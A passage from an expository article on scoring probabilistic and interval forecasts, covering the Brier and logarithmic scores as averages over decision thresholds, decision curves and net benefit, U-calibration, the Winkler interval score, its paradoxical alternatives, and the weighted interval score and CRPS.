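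*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this cost model to A. Ångström's 1922 article about weather warnings. The model assumes that the grower cares only about average costs and that protection works completely. When protection saves only part of the crop, L should be the value of that part. In a bet, the price sets the threshold at the break-even probability, which is why probability scores and trading profits are related.

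The threshold also determines how costly each kind of mistake is. If we measure money in units of L, protection costs c = C/L. A grower with perfect foresight would pay c before a frost and nothing otherwise. Compared with that grower, one who protects the orchard on a frost-free night wastes c, and one who fails to protect it on a freezing night loses 1 instead of c, a difference of 1 − c. At a threshold of 10%, a miss is therefore nine times as costly as a false alarm.

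### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Now suppose that many growers use the same forecast r, and that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each one protects the orchard if r is above their own threshold c. If frost comes, the growers whose thresholds are above r suffer a miss. If it doesn't, those whose thresholds are below r have a false alarm. Twice the average extra loss is

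2 ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − r)² if frost comes, and

2 ∫₀ʳ c dc = r² if it doesn't.

A forecaster's Brier score is twice the average loss from relying on the forecasts, if the probability thresholds at which people act are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Other weights on the thresholds produce other proper scores. Replacing the constant weight of 2 with 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score. That weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%, so the logarithmic score depends much more on decisions where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) credits the general result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Schervish (1989). According to Flores and colleagues, Schervish recognised the formula as an average over yes-or-no decisions that weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

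Accuracy puts all its weight on one threshold, 50%. At that threshold, a miss and a false alarm each carry a loss of one half, so twice the average loss is the share of wrong calls. Finley's warnings would have helped any household with a threshold between 0.85% and 28%, a range that excludes the 50% used by accuracy. A household with a threshold below that range should always shelter, and one with a threshold above it should never shelter based on his forecasts.

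Researchers report accuracy much more often than scores for probabilities. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of such papers used a proper score such as Brier or log loss.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a score is proper exactly when it can be derived from some decision maker's losses. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing whose decisions count, even when the evaluator has no particular decision maker in mind.

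To avoid committing to one set of weights, Ehm and colleagues plot the average loss against the threshold in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the score. Ehm and colleagues extend the method to forecasts of averages and of quantiles, such as the end points of prediction intervals.

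When one ideal forecaster knows everything another knows and more, their curves don't cross, because the better-informed forecaster does at least as well at every threshold. In practice, curves can cross because forecasters misuse some of their information and often know different things.

### Net benefit, and two forecasters who swap ranks

Doctors face many cost–loss problems, such as whether to order a biopsy. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis to compare medical tests and prediction models in terms of what doctors would do with them. At each decision threshold t it calculates the net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines by a formula equivalent to

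net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t).

A true positive is a case where the doctor intervenes and the patient has the disease, and a false positive is one where the doctor intervenes and the patient doesn't. Both are counted as shares of all patients. At a threshold of 10%, a false positive subtracts one ninth as much from net benefit as a true positive adds, because a doctor who would intervene at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody.

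Suppose the orchard freezes on 50 nights out of 100, and two forecasters predict frost there. The "all-clear" forecaster can identify 20 nights that are certain to stay above freezing, and gives them a 0% chance of frost and the other 80 a 62.5% chance. Of those 80, 50 freeze. The "alarm" forecaster can identify 20 nights that are certain to freeze, and gives them a 100% chance of frost and the other 80 a 37.5% chance. Of those 80, 30 freeze.

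Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. With a 50% cut-off, both are right on 70 nights, and both have a Brier score of 0.1875. Even their logarithmic scores are the same. But they are worth different amounts to different growers, as their net benefit per 100 nights shows:

| Decision threshold | All-clear forecaster | Alarm forecaster | Protecting every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
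| 40% | 30 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 20 | −25 |
| 75% | 0 | 20 | −100 |

A grower with cheap protection would normally use it every night, so they benefit most from the all-clear forecaster, who tells them when they can safely skip it. A grower with expensive protection needs to know when frost is nearly certain, so they should listen to the alarm forecaster. The forecasters' ranking reverses at a threshold of 50%, which is the only threshold at which accuracy compares them.

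*Decision curve analysis* describes a similar choice in prostate cancer research, where Nam and colleagues compared two models that estimate the risk of finding cancer in a biopsy. One model, Sunnybrook, ranked patients by risk better. Its area under the curve (the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher risk than one without) was 0.67, against 0.61 for the other model, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model leads to better decisions about biopsies, but a decision curve can show this.

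*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. It also recommends the area under the curve, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease.

Decision curves don't provide a single overall score. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) concludes that the area under the whole curve has no meaningful interpretation. In net benefit, every true positive counts as 1, while the penalty for a false positive grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. In the frost example, protecting every night has a net benefit of −100 at a threshold of 75% and −4,900 at 99%, so an average across thresholds would mostly reflect the highest ones. The losses behind the Brier score don't have this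 problem, because the penalties for a miss and a false alarm always add up to 1.

### Which thresholds should count?

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score is a poor guide to whether a medical model is useful. Doctors deciding on a biopsy might reasonably use risk thresholds between 5% and 20%, but that range gets only 15% of the Brier score's weight. Most of the rest goes to thresholds above 20%, which few doctors would use. A model's Brier score can therefore improve because of changes that would never affect a treatment.

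A single threshold has the opposite problem because it represents only one user. For the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, Flores and colleagues report that researchers have put the risk at which women benefit from preventive treatment at 1.66%, many articles use 2%, and an American expert panel now recommends 3%. Patients also disagree about how much the side effects matter. Net benefit at 2% alone would be little help in judging how well a model serves people with other thresholds.

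Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over a limited range of thresholds, from a to b. The calculation is easy. Any forecast below a becomes a, and any forecast above b becomes b. If r* is the adjusted forecast and y* is the outcome (0 or 1) adjusted in the same way, the average loss over the range is

1/(2(b − a)) × average of [(y − r*)² − (y − y*)²].

Their version omits the factor of one half, which doesn't affect any ranking.

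A test on breast cancer risk data compared four models by the ordinary Brier score and by a version limited to thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model had been trained with an internal threshold of 2%. It came last on the ordinary score, with 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but first on the limited version, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. The limited range accounts for 1.34% of the weight in the ordinary score, so doctors who chose a model by that score would have rejected the best one for their decisions.

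A score restricted to a range of decision thresholds is no longer strictly proper. If the range ends at 3%, forecasts of 5% and 50% score the same, so forecasters have no reason to report honestly which one they believe. This hardly affects a doctor who would treat the patient either way, but it matters a great deal if someone else later uses the forecasts for another decision, such as which patients need an urgent scan.

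When the decision and its costs are known, net benefit at the threshold those costs imply is the most relevant measure. When people disagree about the costs, it is better to evaluate over a limited range of thresholds. Users of a public forecasting benchmark have many different thresholds, so a strictly proper score is a sensible default. Publishing the individual forecasts and outcomes would let each user recalculate the result for their own threshold.

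### Forecasts for unknown users

A forecaster with a good average score can still leave some users worse off than if they had ignored it. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. In a long series of events, half happen. A forecaster gives every event a probability of either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, both for events that happen and for those that don't. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast.

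A user with a threshold of 10% can win 0.9 on each event by correctly betting that it will happen, or 0.1 by correctly betting that it won't. A wrong bet loses the amount that the opposite bet would have won. This user earns an average of 0.3 per event by following the forecaster, but 0.4 by following the constant forecast and always betting yes. The forecaster's mistaken 0% forecasts cause the shortfall, because the user loses 0.9 on each one.

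No choice of score avoids this completely. Kleinberg and colleagues show how to construct, for any proper score with a limited range of values, forecasts that get the same score as the constant forecast but are substantially worse for some user.

Calibration protects users. If the forecaster had said 20% and 80% instead of 0% and 100%, the user with a threshold of 10% would have bet on yes every time and lost nothing by trusting the forecasts. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a forecaster's calibration error is small, no user who trusts the forecasts can do much worse than they would by relying on the base rate.

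Calibration is a stricter requirement than users need. A forecaster who says 50% every time can be perfectly calibrated. If each forecast is moved toward the correct answer by a different amount, always less than a tenth of a percentage point, the forecasts become slightly better, but no two are the same. When events are grouped by forecast, each group then contains only one event. Its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, while its forecast is still close to 50%, so the calibration error becomes very large.

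U-calibration, a measure designed to avoid this, is the largest shortfall against the base-rate forecast under any proper score whose values stay within fixed limits. Checking each decision threshold separately gives this shortfall to within a factor of two. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a forecasting method whose expected total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes in advance. No method can guarantee such slow growth for ordinary calibration error.

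U-calibration works as a safety check but is little use for ranking forecasters. A forecaster who always states the base rate passes it perfectly, and so do both frost forecasters, although they differ greatly in value to any particular grower.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a set of forecasts decision-calibrated when the average loss users would calculate from the probabilities equals the average loss they actually suffer. This must hold for every loss function and decision rule in a specified group.

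For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of frost on 50 nights, of which half freeze, and 80% on another 50, of which 70% freeze. A grower who protects the orchard when the chance of frost is at least 20% does so on all 100 nights. The forecasts imply 60 frosts and 60 occur, so the errors cancel out and the grower's budget is accurate. A grower with a threshold of 60% protects the orchard only on the 80% nights. This grower expects 10 unnecessary protections and 20 unprotected frosts but gets 15 and 25, so a budget based on the forecasts is too small.

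Zhao and colleagues prove that users whose loss functions belong to the specified group know their average loss in advance and can't reduce it by adopting a decision rule meant for a different loss function in the group. Both guarantees apply to averages, so they don't cover the outcome for an individual patient or the accuracy of a particular night's forecast.

The approach is most useful when there are many possible outcomes. Full calibration then requires checking every combination of probabilities, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues showed that far less data is enough if each user chooses among a limited number of actions.

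They tried their correction on a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories. In their example, a hospital used the probabilities to decide whether to treat each patient, and its actual losses were usually much higher than the forecasts implied. After the correction, actual and forecast losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated sets of costs, the correction made losses much easier to predict but reduced them only slightly. It also helped, though less, when there were up to 1,000 image categories.

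Decision calibration needs little data, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient in general, even when users have only two actions. Zhao and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments.

### Choosing a score in practice

Theorists have described all the proper scores in detail but have written much less about how to choose among them. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the literature on that choice "very sparse" and notes that most people pick one of a few familiar scores. Several recent studies have tested whether those scores identify the forecasts that lead to the best decisions. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) distinguishes the "upstream" score of a forecast from the "downstream" cost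 or profit of acting on it.

In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared weather forecasts for Europe in 2021 from Arches, a machine-learning model, and the European weather centre's main system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The two models had similar scores for temperature, particularly 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then calculated what growers would have lost by using each model to decide when to protect plants from frost. They varied the temperature at which plants die and the cost of failing to protect them relative to the cost of protecting them needlessly.

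Relying on Arches 15 days ahead cut losses by up to 15% for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive plants. In a similar test on heat warnings 10 days ahead, Arches reduced losses by up to 9% when the threshold was high. The models differed little when wind-farm operators used them to decide how much power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because those decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds, as the overall score does.

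The researchers invented the cost figures because they couldn't find real ones in a usable form. They also checked each model against a different record of the weather, which could explain part of the differences. Still, the pattern fits the theory that a score averaged over all temperatures can hide opposite results at the low and high ends.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, criticise the standard scores more strongly, calling the weights behind accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score "pathological". Accuracy always counts both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, and the logarithmic score puts enormous weight on cases where one mistake does almost no harm. They also prove that no set of weights on the thresholds can reproduce a ranking by expected calibration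 error, a common measure of miscalibration.

"Pathological" seems too harsh for the Brier score. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point when nobody knows who will use the forecasts, and the alternative from Schneider and colleagues is also a family of proper scores. They ask evaluators to specify which costs are plausible, then average the losses with weights that reflect those costs. Neither side defends accuracy; they disagree about which proper score to use.

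Their most realistic test involved a wind-farm operator who bids to supply electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty for delivering too much or too little. They compared each measure's ranking of forecasting models with the ranking by actual payoff, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The median correlation was −0.16 for the logarithmic score and −0.24 for expected calibration error, so both tended to favour the less profitable models. Two of the new measures had the highest median, 0.16, but their correlations ranged from clearly positive to slightly negative across repeated samples, and a median that low makes them weak guides to which model would earn the most.

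## Scores for intervals and where they fail

Coverage doesn't measure how wide prediction intervals are or how far outcomes fall outside them when they miss. In 1972 the statistician Robert Winkler published a proper score that depends on both.

### Width plus a penalty for misses

Suppose a forecaster gives an interval from l to u at a nominal level of 1 − α, and the outcome is y. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, is

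- u − l if y falls inside the interval,
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below it, and
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above it.

Lower is better. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval costs 20 times as much as a unit of width. Here are the scores, in billions of dollars, for the two revenue intervals from the opening example:

| Reported revenue | $9.6–10.8 billion | $8–12 billion |
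|---|---|---|
| $9.7 billion | 1.2 | 4 |
| $10.9 billion | 3.2 | 4 |
| $14 billion | 65.2 | 44 |

The scores for the narrower interval's two misses differ by 62. The wider interval does worse unless revenue lands well outside the narrower one.

Suppose the forecaster raises the upper end of the interval by a tiny amount d. The width always grows by d, but the penalty falls by (2/α)d if the outcome lies above the interval. If the chance of such an outcome is q, raising the end improves the expected score as long as (2/α)q is greater than 1, or equivalently q is greater than α/2. The expected score is therefore best when the outcome has an α/2 chance of lying above the interval and, by the same argument, an α/2 chance of lying below it. The best 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile, the value that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, to the 95% quantile. Statisticians call such an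 interval equal-tailed.

The formula also describes the costs of a grid operator who reserves enough flexible power to handle any demand between l and u megawatts. If each megawatt of range costs $1 to reserve and each megawatt of demand outside the range costs $20 in emergency measures, the operator's total cost is the interval score at a nominal level of 90%. Deciding whether to reserve each extra megawatt is a cost–loss problem like the fruit grower's, with a cost of $1, a loss of $20 and a decision threshold of 5%. The choice of nominal level therefore implies a ratio of costs. A 50% interval suits an operator who pays four times as much for a megawatt of demand outside the range as for a megawatt of reserve, and a 98% interval suits one who pays 100 times as much.

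If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, intervals centred on zero have these expected scores at α = 0.1:

| Interval | Hit rate | Average width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single point) | 0% | 0 | 15.96 | 15.96 |
| ±1 | 68% | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| ±1.645 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| ±2 | 95% | 4 | 0.34 | 4.34 |
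| ±3 | 99.7% | 6 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

The hit rate keeps rising as the interval widens, but the interval score is lowest at ±1.645, where coverage matches the nominal level. The two forecasters with equal coverage, whose errors had standard deviations of 1 and 2, have expected interval scores of 4.13 and 8.25. The forecaster who gave nine infinite intervals and one absurd point gets an infinite score.

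A short record of interval scores is unreliable because misses are rare but carry large penalties. For the honest forecaster in the table, single scores have a standard deviation of about 3.4. An average over 100 forecasts has a standard error of about 0.34, which is more than the difference in expected score between the ±1.645 and ±2 intervals. Comparing forecasters on the same questions reduces the noise, since a surprising outcome usually worsens all their scores.

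Other formulas have the same best answer, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that essentially only the interval score also meets two requirements. Misses above and below must count equally, and adding the same amount to the interval and the outcome must leave the score unchanged.

In an influential 2007 paper, Gneiting and Raftery treated higher scores as better, but most later work treats lower scores as better (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation*). Readers therefore need to check which convention a publication uses.

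### Why "width minus hits" fails

It might seem simpler to charge for width and give a credit of 1 for every hit. An interval's loss would then be

λ × width − 1 if it contains the outcome, and λ × width if it doesn't,

where λ is the price of a unit of width. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, warned that losses of this kind can lead to paradoxical results.

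Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, illustrate the paradox with a normal outcome that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. One forecaster reports the single point 0. Its width is zero and it has no chance of being exactly right, so its expected loss is 0. Another gives an honest 90% interval, which is 3.29σ wide and has an expected loss of

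3.29λσ − 0.9.

The point forecast has the lower expected loss whenever σ is greater than 0.9/(3.29λ), or about 0.27/λ. At λ = 0.1, the honest interval has an expected loss of −0.57 when σ is 1, which is better than the point's loss of 0. When σ is 3, the interval's expected loss is 0.09, which is worse than the point's even though the point is certain to miss.

Forecasters who knew about this rule would do more than choose between those two answers. With λ still at 0.1, these intervals have the lowest expected loss:

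| σ | Width of an honest 90% interval | Width with the lowest loss | Coverage at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 90% |
| 2 | 6.58 | 4.70 | 76% |
| 3 | 9.87 | 4.53 | 55% |
| 4 | 13.16 | 0 | 0% |

The penalty on width happens to favor 90% intervals when σ is 1. As σ grows, the rule rewards forecasters for giving intervals with lower and lower coverage, until a single point is their best choice. With a smaller penalty, the same problem would appear at a larger σ.

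The interval score avoids this because its penalty grows with how far the outcome falls outside the interval. When σ is 4, the expected score is 63.8 for the point and 16.5 for the honest interval.

Casella and colleagues proposed keeping the reward for hits but changing the penalty for width to width/(width + λ), which never exceeds 1. If the outcome is normally distributed, a single point is then never the best answer. But Askanazi and colleagues point out that the coverage of the best interval still depends on λ and the outcome's distribution. An evaluator who wants 90% intervals would need to know that distribution in advance to choose λ.

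Another possibility is to penalize missing coverage at a fixed rate, such as one percent of width for each percentage point of coverage. But for a normal outcome, lowering coverage from 95% to 94% shortens the interval by about 4%, so at that rate forecasters gain by covering too little. Askanazi and colleagues suggest that a rate of about five percent of width per percentage point would remove this incentive for normal outcomes. The right rate differs for other distributions. This fixed-rate score also uses the logarithm of the width, so anyone who knew the rule beforehand could report a single point and get an infinitely good score.

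### Intervals with unstated tails

A request for a "90% interval" doesn't specify how to split the other 10% between the two sides. A forecaster could leave 5% on each side, or 1% below and 9% above, and both intervals would have 90% coverage. Askanazi and colleagues asked how a researcher should rank two long series of intervals with the same nominal level without being told which quantiles the forecasters used.

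They wanted a score that is best when a forecaster gives the shortest interval with the right coverage, and that an evaluator could calculate without knowing the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles. The methods they examined generally couldn't meet both conditions.

Their example uses a Beta(1,10) distribution. It covers values from 0 to 1, and its density is highest at 0 and falls all the way to 1. They compare two intervals with a nominal level of 75%:

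| | Interval | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Shifted | 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The shortest interval has exactly the right coverage and is about a third narrower than the second, yet it scores worse. It starts at zero, so the 25% of outcomes it misses all fall above its upper end, and they can fall far above it. Askanazi and colleagues made the second interval by deliberately shifting both ends of an equal-tailed interval too high. The correct equal-tailed interval would score slightly better, at 0.255 instead of 0.262.

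The interval score therefore works as intended for forecasters who try to leave equal probability above and below their intervals. It is a poor measure of forecasters who were asked only for 75% coverage and tried to make their intervals as narrow as possible. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters would do better to give whole probability distributions, which evaluators can compare using familiar proper scores.

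Brehmer and Gneiting answered part of the question two years later. They agreed that whole distributions are ideal, but defended equal-tailed intervals as a sound second choice. If the instructions specify equal tails, the interval score is a valid way to compare the answers. They also proved that for many realistic kinds of distribution, no score makes the shortest interval the unique best answer.

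One of their examples shows why. Suppose a repair has a 90% chance of taking less than an hour, with all times in that hour equally likely, and otherwise takes between two and five hours. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 hour. If the 90% is instead spread evenly over the first two hours, the shortest interval becomes 0 to 2 hours.

A forecaster who is 99% sure of the first description and 1% sure of the second gives only an 89.55% chance to the first hour. Reaching 90% also requires all of the second hour, so the shortest 90% interval jumps to 0 to 2 hours. Expected scores can't jump like this because they are averages weighted by the forecaster's beliefs. If the shorter interval has a clearly better expected score under the first description, it will still have a better one after a small enough change in belief. Any score would therefore favor the wrong interval for some forecaster who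 is nearly sure of the first description.

This example needs a gap in the distribution. Brehmer and Gneiting rely on similar gaps in their general proof for continuous quantities, and they left open whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of normal distributions, which have no gaps.

The dispute makes no difference when a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, because the shortest and equal-tailed intervals are then the same. It matters for quantities with lopsided distributions, such as insurance losses or the length of a delay. The shortest interval also depends on how the forecaster expresses the quantity. Askanazi and colleagues note that squaring the ends of the shortest interval for a positive quantity doesn't generally give the shortest interval for its square. Quantiles don't have this problem, because squaring them gives the quantiles of the square.

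Benchmark designers can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles instead of "a 90% interval". If one side matters more, they can ask for unequal tails and adjust the penalties. If an interval should leave 2% of outcomes below it and 8% above, the penalty for each unit of distance outside the interval is 1/0.02 = 50 below and 1/0.08 = 12.5 above, instead of 20 on both sides.

### When the hit rate is the right score

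If every forecaster must give an interval of the same width, none can raise their coverage by widening it. The task is to place the interval where the outcome is most likely to fall. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the hit rate is essentially the only strictly proper score for this task.

A test can count an answer as right if it is within a fixed distance of the truth, provided that the evaluator wants the fixed-width window most likely to contain the outcome. The best answer is the middle of that window, which may differ from the mean or the median. For the Beta(1,10) distribution, the best window of width 0.1 runs from 0 to 0.1 and contains the outcome 65% of the time. A window of the same width centred on the mean, 0.091, contains it only 44% of the time. A forecaster who reports the mean would therefore score worse on average than one who reports 0.05, even if both know the distribution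 perfectly. Percentage tolerances are not fixed windows, because they grow with the outcome.

The result also doesn't say how wide the window should be, and that choice can still decide which forecaster comes first.

### Intervals that miss at the wrong times

A common way to compare intervals is to check that they have the right coverage and then prefer the narrowest. This can go badly wrong if coverage is only right on average. Suppose a forecaster faces 95 questions on which the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and five on which it is 10. The forecaster can give honest intervals throughout, or give a single point on the five hard questions and make up the lost coverage with slightly wider intervals on the other 95. The expected results are:

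| | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest intervals | 90% | 4.77 | 5.98 |
| Points on the hard questions | 90% | 3.68 | 12.04 |

The second set of intervals has the right coverage and is 23% narrower on average, but it is useless on the questions where an interval matters most, and its interval score is twice as bad.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised researchers for testing only whether coverage was right overall, even when the size of errors clearly changed over time. He proposed testing conditional coverage, which requires the chance of a hit to equal the nominal level whatever was known when the forecaster gave the interval. For forecasts one step ahead, this implies that hits and misses should look like independent draws. If a miss today makes a miss tomorrow more likely, the forecaster should have widened tomorrow's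 interval.

Banks often estimate a value at risk, a loss that they should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. This is a one-sided interval, and at 1% it should fail on two or three of 250 trading days. Three failures on consecutive days of a market crash would match that count, but they would suggest that the bank hadn't adjusted its estimate as conditions worsened. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, therefore distinguishes tests of overall coverage from tests of independence.

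Coverage tests can also reject a perfect forecaster when the outcome is a count. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example where the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. There are four correct equal-tailed intervals at a nominal level of 80%. The interval from 1 to 2 covers 80% of outcomes, while the interval from 0 to 3 covers all of them. With enough data, a test for exactly 80% coverage will reject the second interval. Both intervals have an expected interval score of 3, so comparing them by score is still fair.

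### Separating information from miscalibration

A forecaster's intervals can fail in more kinds of circumstances than an evaluator can test. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, start with the information in the interval itself. Their condition, auto-calibration, requires that across all the times a forecaster gives the range $9.6–10.8 billion, for example, 5% of outcomes fall below it and 5% above.

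The obvious difficulty is that a forecaster may give each range only once. Allen and colleagues get around it by assuming that higher intervals generally go with higher outcomes. This lets them pool similar forecasts and estimate the best interval that a reader could have built from the forecaster's own ranking of cases. They can then split the average interval score in much the same way as the Brier score:

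interval score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score of the best single interval that could be used for every question. Discrimination is how much a reader could improve on that score by using the forecasts after correcting them. Miscalibration is how much worse the original intervals score than the corrected ones.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise with equal variances. These are the results for five of their six forecasters, all giving 90% intervals:

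| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Gives the same interval every time | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Blends the right forecast with a shifted one | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Always shifts the forecast up or down by 1 | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| Gives either the constant interval or one with the wrong sign | 73% | 3.95 | 10.46 |

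The first three forecasters have nearly the same coverage, and the constant forecaster's 91% is as close to the target as any. Their interval scores differ widely because the constant forecaster uses no information about individual cases. The last two have the same coverage, but one has a much worse score because its misses fall further outside its intervals. The best forecaster's score of 4.23 is about one standard error above the theoretical 4.13, so the difference is probably due to chance.

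The method fails to credit a forecaster for discrimination when its higher intervals go with lower outcomes. For example, the sixth forecaster knew the predictable part but always reported it with the wrong sign, and scored 14.55. A reader could have reversed the sign and done as well as the best forecaster. Allen and colleagues reasonably reply that such forecasts are unlikely in practice.

They also compared eight methods of predicting how many comments a Facebook post would get, using 8,190 posts. All eight had coverage between 89% and 91%. Three of them show how little coverage and width reveal together:

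| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests, adjusted for the difficulty of each case | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |
| Neural network with a conformal correction | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Neural network without the correction | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |

Someone who chose the narrowest intervals with the right coverage would have picked the corrected network, but its penalties averaged about 5.1 per post, compared with 2.8 for the uncorrected one. Since both missed about equally often, the corrected network's misses must have been roughly twice as far outside the interval on average.

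Allen and colleagues say that the decomposition usually needs at least 500 cases. On a set of 433 school test results, most of the eight methods had more miscalibration than discrimination, so a constant interval would have scored better. The set is slightly below the recommended minimum, so these estimates deserve some caution.

### From one interval to a whole distribution

A single 90% interval leaves out how likely the values inside it are. Forecasters can give more detail by stating a median and several intervals at different levels. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine them in a weighted interval score. With a median m and K intervals, the usual version is

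1/(K + ½) × [½|y − m| + sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score at level 1 − αₖ)].

Multiplying an interval score by α/2 leaves the distance of a miss plus α/2 times the width. Suppose our revenue forecaster gives a median of $10.2 billion, a 50% interval of $9.95–10.45 billion and the 90% interval of $9.6–10.8 billion, and revenue turns out to be $10.9 billion. The parts are:

- median: ½ × 0.7 = 0.35
- 50% interval: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.575
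- 90% interval: 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.16

They add up to 1.085, and dividing by 2.5 gives a loss of 0.43, in billions of dollars like the forecast. A point forecast of $10.2 billion alone would have had an absolute error of 0.7, so stating the uncertainty reduced the loss. If revenue had been exactly $10.2 billion, the loss would have been 0.07 for the intervals and zero for the point forecast.

An evaluator can also split the weighted score into a width component and penalties for forecasting too high or too low. In an influenza example from Bracher and colleagues, two models had intervals of similar width. One model's 80% intervals contained every outcome, and the other's contained 88% of them. The second model's coverage was closer to 80%, but it scored worse because of the penalties for its misses.

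As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, the CRPS is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for a threshold forecast, such as whether revenue will be at most $10 billion. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold, so the evaluator no longer has to pick one.

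For example, a forecaster who thinks revenue is equally likely to be anywhere from $9 billion to $11 billion has F(x) = (x − 9)/2 within that range. The CRPS is 0.17 if revenue is $10 billion and 0.67 if it is $11 billion. For a single point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of exactly $10 billion would score 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The CRPS averages the Brier score over revenue levels, and the Brier score is an average over the probabilities at which people act. The CRPS is therefore a sensible summary for readers who care about different revenue levels and act at different probabilities. A lender who cares only whether revenue falls below $8 billion would be better served by a version that gives more weight to low values, because questions about ordinary revenue levels near $10 billion would otherwise dominate the score.

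The CRPS and the logarithmic score can disagree about a forecast that was badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of how many hospital beds a region will need. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The region then needs 190 beds. Lower is better on both of the scores they compare. The first forecast does slightly better on the logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69) because its wider spread gave 190 a higher probability. The second does better on the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS (87.8 against 103.9), because it was closer to 190.

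A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Neither would have been enough, but the second would have left fewer patients without a bed. Bracher and colleagues prefer scores that take distance into account when outcomes are hard to predict. They accept that the logarithmic score may be better when a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

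### Large and small quantities

Interval scores and the CRPS are in the same units as the outcome, so large quantities dominate an average. A 90% interval with a width equal to 12% of revenue has a width penalty of $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $10 billion and $12 million for one with revenue of $100 million. A benchmark that averaged the two scores would mostly measure skill on the larger company.

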